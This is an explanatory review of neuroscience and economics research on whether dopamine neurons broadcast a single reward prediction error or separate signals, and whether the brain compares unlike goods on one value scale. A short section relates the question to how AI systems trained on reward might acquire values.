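# Does the brain learn from one reward currency or many prediction-error signals?

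## What the question means

Animals and people learn partly from prediction errors. When an outcome is better or worse than they expected, the difference changes what they expect and do next time. Neurons that release the chemical dopamine carry some of these errors. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have argued over whether those neurons all send a single number about reward or a set of signals about different things. Economists and brain-imaging researchers have a related argument about whether the brain compares unlike goods on a single scale when it chooses between them.

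A thirsty mouse near something frightening faces both problems. Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, let thirsty mice out of a shelter into an arena with water in it. In some sessions an unfamiliar object, which the researchers called a monster, stood at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the object charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse went home, but it never hurt the mice. At the first encounter every mouse crossed the line, and most then fled without drinking. Later that day, more and more mice turned back before the object moved. Over several days they got better at reaching the water, though they still hurried home faster than when the object was absent.

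*Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling in the tail of striatum* (Kamath, Lodder and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with drops of liquid food. Once the monster was there, well-fed mice collected almost none, while hungry mice collected more and went for the food sooner.

In such a trial, the mouse's brain may count the drink as a plus and the fright as a minus, and learn from the total. Or one circuit may learn about water from one signal while another learns about the monster from a different signal, and the brain combines what they learned only when the mouse has to decide where to run.

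### Reward, value and error

A reward is an outcome that an animal will work to get. Theorists write it as a number, r, which is positive for water given to a thirsty mouse, for example, and negative for a shock. The value of a situation, or state, is the reward that the animal can expect to follow from it, with later reward counting for less. The value of an action is defined in the same way.

A prediction error is what happened minus what the learner expected. It can concern anything the brain predicts, such as the loudness of a tone or the flavour of a drink. A reward prediction error (RPE) concerns only reward. It is the reward that arrives, plus the reward the animal now expects to follow, minus the reward it expected a moment before.

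A teaching signal changes the connections of the circuits that receive it, and so changes what they learn. Neurons whose firing matches an error are good candidates for carrying such a signal, but confirming this requires interfering with the signal and seeing whether learning changes. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) did this by giving mice two fluids, one of which rehydrated them better. Mice quickly came to prefer that fluid, but the preference did not form when the researchers silenced a group of dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk.

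Reinforcement learning is learning from reward which actions bring more reward over time. In an artificial neural network, a training program scores the network's behaviour with a number, the reward, and adjusts the network's connection strengths to make behaviour that scores better than expected more likely. Because the reward acts on the network by changing these connections, the trained network may or may not represent reward or pursue it.

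Reward often comes long after the action that earned it, and temporal-difference (TD) learning is a way round the wait. As Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, explain it, the learner doesn't try to add up all future reward. It predicts the reward due now plus its own prediction at the next moment, and when that moment comes it moves the old prediction toward the new one. The error that drives the correction is

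δ = r + γ V(next) − V(now)

where V(now) is the value of the present state, V(next) the value of the state that follows, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The learner then adds a fraction of δ, the learning rate, to V(now).

Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and γ be 1. The animal cannot predict when the light will come on, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero. On the first trial the light also has a value of zero and produces no error. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of that is added to the light's value, raising it to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5, and so does the juice, because it is now only 0.5 better than expected.

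| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The two errors add up to 1 on every trial. The animal gets the same amount of good news each time, and learning moves the news earlier, from the juice to the light. With enough trials the light comes to be worth 1 and the juice produces no error at all. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. (With γ at 0.9, each further step of delay between light and juice would take a tenth off the light's value.)

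The equation has no term for the kind of reward that arrived. If the experimenter swaps the juice for a food the animal likes equally, δ is zero, even if the swap surprises the animal. Yet dopamine neurons can respond to such swaps, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in their review, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. Such results are one reason researchers still debate whether the brain learns from a single number.

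### The dopamine neurons and their targets

Dopamine neurons are few and sit close together in the midbrain, but their fibres branch to large parts of the rest of the brain. This anatomy suggested a broadcast long before anyone could record from the separate branches. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the broadcast is a TD error, and matched recordings from monkeys to the equation above.

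One cluster of these neurons is the ventral tegmental area (VTA), which projects mainly to the ventral striatum and the frontal cortex. The striatum is a large structure beneath the cortex that takes in information about what the animal perceives and does, and helps to select actions. Its lower front part, the ventral striatum, includes the nucleus accumbens. Dudhabhate and Costa judge that TD-like errors are clearest on the path from the VTA to the accumbens. The rear part, called the tail of the striatum, gets its dopamine from other neurons, which respond to threat and novelty. When people make choices in a brain scanner, the region whose activity most consistently tracks subjective value is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobe.

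In the monster experiment, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the object charged and did not respond to water, while dopamine in the neighbouring part rose for water but not for the charge. The recordings from the neighbouring part came from only three mice, but Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also mapped the striatum in 66 other mice and found that dopamine increased with the loudness of a tone only in the tail.

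### Four hypotheses in one phrase

"One currency or many signals" runs together four claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence about another.

The common currency hypothesis holds that the brain chooses between unlike goods, such as food, water and safety, by comparing them on a single neural scale. It makes no claim about how the brain learned what each is worth. Behaviour gives it mixed support. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, repeatedly offered mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water. On the simplest version of a common scale, a mouse with balanced needs should be close to indifferent and should switch often. Instead, the mice stuck with one reward for long runs and then changed abruptly, and with needs roughly balanced they repeated their last choice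 more than 90 percent of the time. The last choice predicted the next better than need did. Still, the mice were more likely to pick water the greater their thirst was relative to their hunger, so they were weighing their needs to some extent.

Under the single broadcast error hypothesis, all dopamine neurons send the same one-number reward prediction error, and circuits learn different things from it only because they were doing different things when it arrived. This is the classic theory, and few now defend it for every dopamine neuron. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls the original reward-error account "probably too simple". A commentary, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), argues that newer data reaffirm the temporal-difference (TD) rule, provided the theory allows for what the animal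 believes about the task. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the commentary concerns the neurons on the path to the ventral striatum, which could follow the TD rule closely while dopamine neurons elsewhere did something else.

A milder departure is the hypothesis of many errors about one reward, in which neurons send different errors that all concern the same total reward. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson describe dopamine neurons in mice that received unpredictable amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Each cell had an amount at which its firing did not change, as if that were the amount it predicted. This amount differed from cell to cell, so some cells were in effect optimistic and others pessimistic. Errors can also differ because the neurons use different information. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025), a modelling paper on how zebra finches learn their song,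 lists a current theory in which each neuron's TD error covers only part of what the cortex represents. One neuron might then compute its error from what the mouse sees and another from where the mouse is, but both would include the same water reward.

Errors about separate outcomes would be a larger break from the idea of a single reward currency. On this hypothesis, different systems send errors about different things, such as reward, threat or the animal's own actions, with no common quantity underlying them. The tail of the striatum looks like a good example, because dopamine there rises when a threat charges at the animal, whereas an error about total reward should fall. But a separate signal need not be an error. In *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local…*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recorded from both ends of the striatum at once. Ventral dopamine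 tracked how fast the mouse was approaching its current goal, whether water or shelter, as a TD error should. Tail dopamine tracked how near the threat was and how the mouse was oriented to it, which looks more like a signal of the current situation than a prediction error. The two regions also don't divide cleanly into one for reward and one for threat, since mice that had lost the dopamine neurons projecting to the ventral striatum were worse at avoiding the threat too.

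The brain may not need separate regions for separate errors, either. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine in two regions of the rat striatum tracked errors about neutral cues while the rats learned which cue came after which, and tracked errors about reward when reward was at stake.

### One scale, several teachers

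The brain can compare rewards on one scale, a common currency, even if no single broadcast error trained their values. Suppose a mouse can get water from a left spout and food from a right one. Its brain stores a water value for the left spout and a food value for the right, each equal to 1 and each learned from its own error. To choose, the brain multiplies the water value by thirst and the food value by hunger, then picks the larger result. With thirst at 0.9 and hunger at 0.3, the mouse goes left. Once it has drunk enough to bring thirst down to 0.1, it goes right without relearning either value, because 0.3 for food is now larger than 0.1 for water.

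Now suppose there is only one error and one stored number per spout, 0.9 on the left and 0.3 on the right. When thirst drops, the left spout keeps its 0.9 until drinks now worth 0.1 lower it. With a learning rate of 0.5, it falls to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2, so the mouse takes three drinks before it prefers food. A learner with a single error can avoid this delay by treating "thirsty" and "not thirsty" as different states, but it must then learn a value for each. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 model of how animals adapt to changing needs, instead keeps a value and an error for each type of reward. The paper supports this model with preliminary evidence that some dopamine neurons encode the error for one type of reward more strongly than for another.

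Recordings with food and water support both answers, depending on when the activity is measured. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025), mice learned that one tone meant food and another meant water. In thirsty mice, 62 percent of the VTA dopamine neurons responded to both tones, and in hungry mice 72 percent did. The response was larger to the tone for whatever the mouse lacked. When the researchers switched on hunger-promoting neurons in well-fed mice, the response to the food tone grew but the response to the water tone did not. This is roughly what a shared signal would look like if current need set the size of r.

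To study what happens after swallowing, Grove and colleagues, an overlapping team, put water or liquid food straight into the stomach and found that a neuron's response to one did not predict its response to the other. Many neurons became active about ten minutes after the mouse drank, as the water reached the blood. So the same small region may use something close to a common scale for cues that last seconds, but separate signals for the food and water the body absorbs over tens of minutes.

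### Why the answer matters for AI

Neuroscience and AI have shared ideas about reward for decades. TD learning grew out of models of animal conditioning and was later used to train programs that play backgammon and chess. AI researchers already had an algorithm that learns both optimistic and pessimistic predictions when neurons that seem to do the same were found in the brain. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson took this as a sign that AI research was on the right track.

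People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, look to the brain for clues about what a system trained on reward will end up caring about. Human beings are the best-known case of a learning process that produced lasting attachments, such as those to particular people, to honesty or to a garden. Several theories of how AI systems acquire values rely on that case. One is shard theory, which describes values as many learned influences on decisions, each active in the contexts where reward reinforced it.

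How far the case carries over to artificial networks depends partly on how the brain's learning signals are wired. If dopamine broadcasts one number, then people acquired their attachments under a teaching signal much like the one that trains an artificial network, and a network trained on a single reward might develop similarly varied attachments. If instead separate circuits learn about threat, food and neutral events from their own errors, some of the variety in human values may come from the variety of signals, which a network with a single reward lacks. Neither conclusion follows automatically, because a single reward can teach different things in different situations, and several errors can feed into one comparison, as they did at the two spouts.

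## The single-signal theory of dopamine, 1972 to 2016

### Blocking and the first error rule

Early learning theorists assumed that an animal links a cue with an outcome if the two keep occurring close together in time. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found, in rats, that this is not enough. In a typical version of the experiment, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. Then the experimenter adds a sound to the light, and food follows just as reliably. When the rat later hears the sound alone, it acts as if the sound predicts nothing. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rat already knows about the light blocks it from learning about the sound.

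Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a rule in 1972. They gave each cue an associative strength, V, which stands for how strongly the animal expects the outcome after that cue. After a trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α β (λ − ΣV)

Here λ (lambda) is the total strength that the outcome can support, ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, and α and β reflect how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The part in brackets is the prediction error. If λ is 1 and the light already has a strength of 1 while the sound has 0, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the rat learns nothing about the sound. If each cue had its own error, the sound's would be 1 − 0 = 1, and the rat would learn about it as readily as it once learned about the light. Blocking therefore suggests that cues share a prediction error.

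The single-signal theory of dopamine grew from this shared error, but blocking supports only part of the theory. In Kamin's design, several cues predict one outcome, so the result doesn't show whether different outcomes, such as food and water or food and shock, also share an error. Early experiments also suggested that the error covers more than value. Dudhabhate and Costa recount that experimenters could restore learning about the added cue by changing either the outcome's amount or its sensory properties.

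The Rescorla-Wagner rule updates once per trial and doesn't represent time within a trial. It can't explain how animals learn when to respond, or how a cue that preceded only another cue, never food, can still influence behaviour. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto addressed both problems by using the TD equation to compute an error at every moment. In the earlier example, the light gained value from the juice, and a tone that regularly came before the light would gain value from the light in the same way.

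Sutton and Barto also replaced associative strength, which nobody had defined clearly, with value. This represented every kind of reward with a single number, r. This is harmless in a backgammon program, whose designer decides what counts as reward, but it is a substantial assumption about an animal that needs water, food and safety.

### The 1997 recordings

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the algorithm with more than a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. The neurons responded in three ways:

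- Before the monkey had learned the task, the juice set off a short burst of firing.
- After several days of training, the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer produced one.
- When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come.

These are the errors of 1, 0 and −1 in the earlier juice example. The dip is perhaps the most striking, because it came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark when the juice was due. When a fully expected drop of juice came half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again.

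To reproduce this timing, Schultz and colleagues had to add an assumption to the algorithm. In their model the light starts a chain of internal signals, the first active one time step later, the second two steps later, and so on. Each has its own weight, and the weight changes only if its signal is active when an error occurs. The model can then learn that juice is due, say, 20 steps after the light. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents elapsed time. (Which circuit computes the difference between successive values is still in dispute.)

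The bursts looked much the same whether the monkey got apple or juice, and air puffs to the hand or drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce them, as one would expect of a signal about reward in general. But only 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded this way. Dudhabhate and Costa see the remaining 20 to 45 percent as an early hint of the diversity that later work uncovered. New objects also activated the neurons for the first few presentations, even without a reward, which a reward prediction error alone doesn't explain.

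The basic pattern has held up well. *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) reported that the responses of dopamine neurons in monkeys followed changes in reward prediction within individual episodes of learning. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* lists more than twenty monkey studies that found reward prediction errors.

### Why a broadcast suited the anatomy

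When a dopamine neuron fires, the impulse travels down all the branches of its axon, the fibre that carries its output, so distant targets receive much the same signal at about the same time. Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, list other features that suggest a shared signal. Dopamine neurons release dopamine into the fluid between cells as well as at synapses, they can couple to each other electrically, and their firing tends to rise and fall together. It would be hard to send separate signals to different targets through such a system. Schultz and colleagues made a similar argument about the inputs: signals from many brain regions converge so heavily on the VTA that, in their model, they arrive as one number.

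A single error signal can still produce different learning in different circuits. In the striatum, dopamine fibres end on the same spines as fibres from the cortex. In the 1997 model, a connection changes in proportion to its own recent activity multiplied by the error. Suppose a monkey sees the light, reaches for the lever and gets unexpected juice. Dopamine rises across much of the striatum, but only the connections that were just active, such as those linking the sight of the light to the reach, grow stronger. These connections already hold the information about what the monkey did, so the dopamine signal can work without carrying it.

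Schultz and colleagues pointed out that this arrangement makes credit assignment difficult. If an animal can't tell which stimulus caused a rise in dopamine, it may learn to approach food when it needs water. They thought that a single number might be enough only when the choices are limited, and that realistic behaviour also requires signals about the type of reward. They guessed that other brain structures analyse those details without providing especially good teaching signals. They also worried that one cortical area would have to learn from errors caused by another area's bad predictions, and suggested that local activity might make nearby dopamine terminals more sensitive. Later summaries often included fewer caveats. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) described dopamine neurons as emitting "a global reward signal" to the striatum and frontal cortex.

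### Does the firing fit the equation?

The early recordings showed that dopamine neurons' firing rose and fell as the theory predicted, but not whether it changed by the right amounts. Bayer and Glimcher (2005) tested this with two monkeys in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*. On each four-second trial, the monkey could look at a target whenever it liked, but it got water only if it looked during a hidden time window. Looking at the start of the window earned 0.2 ml, and waiting until the end earned 0.28 ml. The window moved without warning about every 100 trials, so rewards kept varying.

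They recorded 81 neurons and analysed the 50 with at least 100 trials each. They looked for the combination of the current reward and the ten before it that best predicted each neuron's firing, rather than assuming an equation. The current reward had a large positive weight, and the previous ones had negative weights that shrank toward zero the further back they were. A learner that keeps a running average of rewards and subtracts it from each new one would produce this pattern. The best-fitting learning rate was about 0.7, which means the last reward makes up 70 percent of the prediction, the one before it 21 percent and the one before that about 6 percent. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons, though on average it accounted for only 29 percent of the variation in a neuron's firing.

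The fit held only when the reward was better than expected. When the reward fell well short of the prediction, the neurons went silent, however large the shortfall. A neuron with a resting rate of about five spikes a second fires less than once on average in the 150 milliseconds that Bayer and Glimcher measured, so its firing had little room to decrease. They suggested that another system, perhaps serotonin neurons, might carry the negative errors, which would mean two teaching signals instead of one. They also gave reasons for caution. Nearly all of their negative errors came from trials with no reward, and the length of a pause might carry information that a spike count misses.

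A second complication was that the size of the error on one trial did not predict how the monkey changed its timing on the next. These well-trained animals seemed to be following a simple search strategy, while their dopamine neurons kept computing errors that had little effect on when they looked. A good fit between the equation and the neurons' firing therefore could not show that animals learn from the signal.

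### Undoing blocking with light

That required creating the error artificially. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used Kamin's design. They gave rats a gene that makes dopamine neurons in the VTA fire when light reaches them through an implanted optical fibre. Over 14 or 15 sessions, the rats first learned that a 30-second sound meant they could get sugar water from a port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound. Because the sound already fully predicted the sugar, normal rats should learn little about the lamp.

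Each time a rat in the main group got sugar during those four days, the researchers stimulated its dopamine neurons with light for one second, at 20 pulses a second. One control group received the same light pulses but lacked the gene. Another had the gene but received the stimulation between trials. On the test day, the lamp came on alone, with no sugar or stimulation. On the first trial, the main group spent more time at the port than either control group. The effect was brief, and when averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

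In a second set of experiments, which gave stronger results, Steinberg and colleagues taught rats that a sound meant sugar, then replaced the sugar with plain water or left it out. Rats normally lose interest soon after such a change. When the researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons at the moment the sugar was due, the rats kept going to the delivery port much longer, and some of the difference remained the next day without stimulation. The stimulated rats still slowed down somewhat, perhaps because the artificial burst did not fully cancel the natural dip in dopamine firing, or because other circuits were also learning that the sugar had gone.

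To test whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar taste better, the researchers gave rats two flavours of sugar water and paired one with stimulation. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This favours the explanation that the burst acted as a prediction error.

The experiment shows that a burst in VTA dopamine neurons at the right moment is enough to cause learning. It is much weaker evidence about what natural bursts signal. The light activated many neurons at once, so it would have hidden any differences between them. Changing an outcome's flavour can also undo blocking, so an error about flavour might produce the same behaviour as an error about value.

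### Combining kinds of reward

If dopamine carries one number, a neuron should respond the same way to any two rewards that an animal values equally, even if the rewards differ. In *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (2014), Lak, Stauffer and Schultz trained two monkeys with six pictures. Some pictures signalled blackcurrant juice, others a second juice (strawberry for one monkey, orange for the other), and others an even chance of either. The amount was either a fixed 0.45 ml or a gamble between 0.3 and 0.6 ml.

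Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant, and one also liked to gamble. Their choices were consistent. In all 20 sets of three pictures, a monkey that usually chose the first over the second and the second over the third also usually chose the first over the third. The researchers measured each picture's value by offering it against varying amounts of blackcurrant juice. The value was the amount, in millilitres, at which the monkey chose the picture and the juice equally often.

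The researchers then showed the pictures one at a time while recording from 77 neurons. Low-value pictures produced dips in firing and high-value pictures produced bursts. Two pictures of equal value produced indistinguishable responses, even when the juices or risks differed. Responses varied significantly with value in two thirds of the individual neurons. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, which reports recordings from 83 neurons, linked the responses to utility, meaning how much an extra drop of juice was worth to the monkey. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) had monkeys bid for juice. The bids for the same amount varied from trial to trial, and dopamine responses varied with them.

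These results are good evidence that dopamine neurons can combine several features of a reward into one value. The evidence is weaker for rewards that serve different needs. Two fruit juices both quench thirst, so a neuron that responded only to drinks would pass a test that compares them. Lak and colleagues also compared juice with banana and reported that the responses again followed the monkey's preferences, but that comparison used only 19 neurons from one animal. *Reward Bases* cautions that the sample is small, but takes its own preliminary evidence for reward-specific errors from the same recordings.

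### One curve for every neuron

An average across neurons can look like a single signal even if the individual neurons differ, so Eshel and colleagues compared individual neurons in mice. They identified dopamine neurons by making them sensitive to light and checking that they fired when illuminated, which is more reliable than judging by spike shape. Thirsty mice received varying amounts of water, sometimes without warning and sometimes after an odour that predicted when the water would come but not how much.

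The 40 identified neurons differed greatly in how strongly they responded. For the largest drop of water, some added only 2 spikes a second to their resting rate and others almost 30. But the curve relating firing to the amount of water had nearly the same shape in each neuron. Eshel and colleagues drew one average curve and multiplied it by a single number for each neuron. On average, this accounted for 84 percent of the variation in a neuron's responses to the different amounts.

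The effect of expectation scaled in the same way. The warning odour lowered responses to water by about 3 spikes a second on average, and by more in neurons that responded strongly. With a drop of 2.5 microlitres, one neuron went from 3.3 spikes a second to 1.5 and another from 7.5 to 3. A second task, with 31 neurons, kept the amount of water fixed and used odours to signal a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of getting it. The response to the water was about 8, 54 and 80 percent smaller than when the water was a complete surprise, and each percentage was roughly the same across neurons. The neurons also shared random fluctuations, so when one fired a little more than usual on a trial, another recorded at the same time tended to do so too.

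This is the most direct evidence for a single broadcast error, because a target that received input from any handful of these neurons would get nearly the same information. Eshel and colleagues also found that giving each neuron its own threshold, the amount of water needed to make it respond, did not improve the fit. Other researchers later challenged this conclusion. They reanalysed the recordings to test an idea from AI, that some neurons learn optimistic predictions and others pessimistic ones, and found differences between neurons that were consistent with the idea.

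### Signals these experiments would have missed

Almost all of this evidence comes from animals working for pleasant food or drink in tasks they had practised for a long time. Under those conditions, separate errors about different outcomes would look just like a single error about total reward. If some dopamine neurons signal errors about juice and others signal errors about threat, but the experiment varies only the juice and never includes a threat, then the threat error stays at zero and the juice error equals the total. The two theories make different predictions only when the experimenter varies both. Similarly, a neuron that signals errors about movement will respond little in a monkey that has made the same eye movement thousands of times, and a neuron that responds to novelty will stop responding after a few presentations. Dudhabhate and Costa point out more generally that dopamine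 signals mostly fit a simple TD model in tasks that such a model can solve.

The way researchers chose their neurons also favoured the theory. Bayer and Glimcher accepted a cell as a dopamine neuron only if it fired slowly, had a long spike and responded to unexpected liquid. Lak and colleagues tested 80 neurons and left out the three that did not respond to unexpected reward. A dopamine neuron that responded only to threat would have been excluded from both studies. The light-based method that Eshel and colleagues used avoids much of this circularity, but the 40 neurons they analysed all belonged to a cluster of reward-responsive cells and came from one part of the VTA.

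Schultz's own position has shifted. In *Updating dopamine reward signals*, Schultz (2013) called the reward signal uniform in its time course but varied "in many other aspects". Schultz (2019) wrote in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* that dopamine's different signals "seem to defy a simple unifying concept". In that account, the fast response begins with an unselective burst that reflects how intense or new a stimulus is, and the reward error follows a fraction of a second later. Slower, smaller changes accompany movement and motivation and vary more from neuron to neuron. Schultz still holds that most dopamine neurons carry the fast reward error.

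## A common scale for choosing between unlike goods, since 2006

### Why economists expect a single scale

The monkeys that Lak and colleagues tested chose consistently among juices and gambles. Economists argue more generally that when someone can choose between any two goods in a set and does so consistently, numbers on one scale can reproduce all the choices, however unlike the goods are. For example, if a woman takes tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water, we can give tea the number 3, coffee 2 and water 1, and she always takes the drink with the higher number. If she took water over tea instead, no numbers would work, because tea's would have to be higher than coffee's, coffee's higher than water's, and water's higher than tea's. Economists call this kind of consistency transitivity. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015), a primer, describes the common scale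 as a central axiom of economic models of choice.

The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would also fit the woman's choices, since simple choices reveal only an order. Measuring how much better one good is than another requires trade-offs between amounts, or gambles. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recount how Daniel Bernoulli used a gamble in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with every further toss. Each ending adds 50 cents to the average prize (a half chance of $1, a quarter chance of $2, and so on), so the average is infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that people choose by the subjective value of money, which grows with the logarithm of the amount. For a player who considers only the prize, this makes the gamble worth a sure $2.

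Even this founding example is weak evidence for a scale inside the head. Hayden and Niv note that a value curve that flattens quickly enough to fit this gamble doesn't fit people's choices in other settings, and that rules of thumb more accurately predict what people will pay to play it.

Most economists claim only that people behave as if they compared values. In 1953 Milton Friedman likened them to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had calculated the angles, though he may know no geometry. The tea drinker could simply follow a list, choosing tea if there is any, otherwise coffee, otherwise water. Her choices would be transitive even if her brain never computed a number for any drink. Neuroeconomists make the stronger claim that the brain does compute these numbers, and they need evidence from the brain to support it.

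### An exchange rate between juices

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for the numbers in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe above the eyes. In their 2006 experiment, monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explain how such choices yield a measure of value. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple. If value grows in proportion to amount, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple, and the researchers can express every offer in drops of apple:

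| Offer | Value of the grape | Value of the apple | Value of the chosen juice | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grape or 5 apple | 6 | 5 | 6 | grape |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | 6 | 3 | 6 | grape |
| 1 grape or 5 apple | 3 | 5 | 5 | apple |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons. "Offer value" cells followed the value of one particular juice, "chosen value" cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and "taste" cells responded to the type of juice it chose. These variables explained the recordings better than others the researchers tried, including total value and the difference in value. The neurons responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

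Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) reported that these neurons assign values to different goods on a common scale. Only the chosen value cells show this directly. An offer value cell for grape juice responds only to grape juice, and because more juice is always worth more, its firing could reflect either the amount or the value. A chosen value cell responds equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple, which requires measuring both juices on the same scale. But chosen value is defined only once the monkey has chosen, and *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) counts it among the outputs of the decision. The clearest signal on a common scale may therefore result from the comparison between goods, although it seemed to explain how that comparison is made.

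Later experiments strengthened the case for the inputs by varying more than juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe monkeys that traded the amount of juice against delay or physical effort, while orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value implied by these trade-offs. Monkeys also traded between goods much less alike than two juices. Male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters, and orbitofrontal activity again matched the trade.

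If a good has one value, that value should stay the same when the alternative changes. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares a follow-up experiment to choosing from a restaurant menu, where the neurons respond to steak the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai connect this to transitivity. A monkey that takes A over B, B over C and C over A can be choosing by value only if the values change with the alternative. Neurons whose responses don't depend on the alternative could therefore explain why animals usually choose transitively.

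Hayden and Niv read the wider literature differently. In recordings from 1999, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These neurons seem to signal a preference, which the brain can form only after comparing the options. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain the same recordings by range adaptation. A neuron has a maximum firing rate, so it adjusts its range of firing to the values currently on offer. Three drops bring the neuron to its maximum when the largest offer is three, but less than a third of the way there when the largest offer is ten.

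Timing could distinguish the two explanations. A signal of preference should change as soon as the alternative does, whereas full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. However, some adaptation happens from one trial to the next, which makes the test less conclusive. If range adaptation is right, a circuit can decode a good's value from a neuron's firing only if it also has information about the current range.

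Hayden and Niv also question whether orbitofrontal neurons encode value. Most show no relation to it, and among the rest some fire more for better options and others fire less. Since experiments typically offer only a few options, neurons that encode which option is which would sometimes match the order of values by chance. The effects of satiety are evidence that such chance matches aren't the whole explanation. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review of orbitofrontal theories, describes recordings in which responses to an odour weakened once the animal had drunk its fill of the juice paired with it. The odour still signalled the same juice, but the juice was now worth less to the animal.

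Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test, in which a monkey sees together for the first time two pictures that each signal 0.1 ml of juice. If the neurons use a true scale, they should respond as they do to a single picture that signals 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this.

### Scanning people while they set prices

People can state a price, which makes their values easier to measure. Researchers often use an auction in which a volunteer bids, say, €2 for a snack, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the volunteer buys the snack at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. Volunteers do best by bidding exactly what the snack is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

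*Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* (2009) reports an experiment in which people made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles while in a brain scanner. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) rose with how much a person valued each type of good, and a single area within it showed this pattern for all three.

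A single experiment might find such an area by chance, so several groups pooled the published scans. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, concluded that one part of the vmPFC is the brain's main site for a shared scale of value. But their analysis covered only the vmPFC and its surroundings, so it could not show how the rest of the brain compared.

In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined results from across the whole brain, using 206 studies with a total of 3,857 participants. They excluded analyses limited to regions the experimenters had picked in advance, since these would have biased the results toward those regions. For each point in the brain, they calculated the share of studies that reported an effect within 10 millimetres and compared it with the share expected if the effects were scattered at random.

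They also tried to separate value from arousal. A region that follows value should be most active for a large gain and least active for a large loss, while one that follows arousal should be active for both. Experiments that include only rewards can't distinguish the two. Across the 206 studies, activity in the anterior insula, the thalamus, the dorsal and posterior striatum and the upper middle part of the frontal lobe sometimes rose with value and sometimes fell, which suggests arousal. Activity in the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum mostly rose with value. This was true for money and for basic rewards such as juice, both when people made a decision and when they received the outcome.

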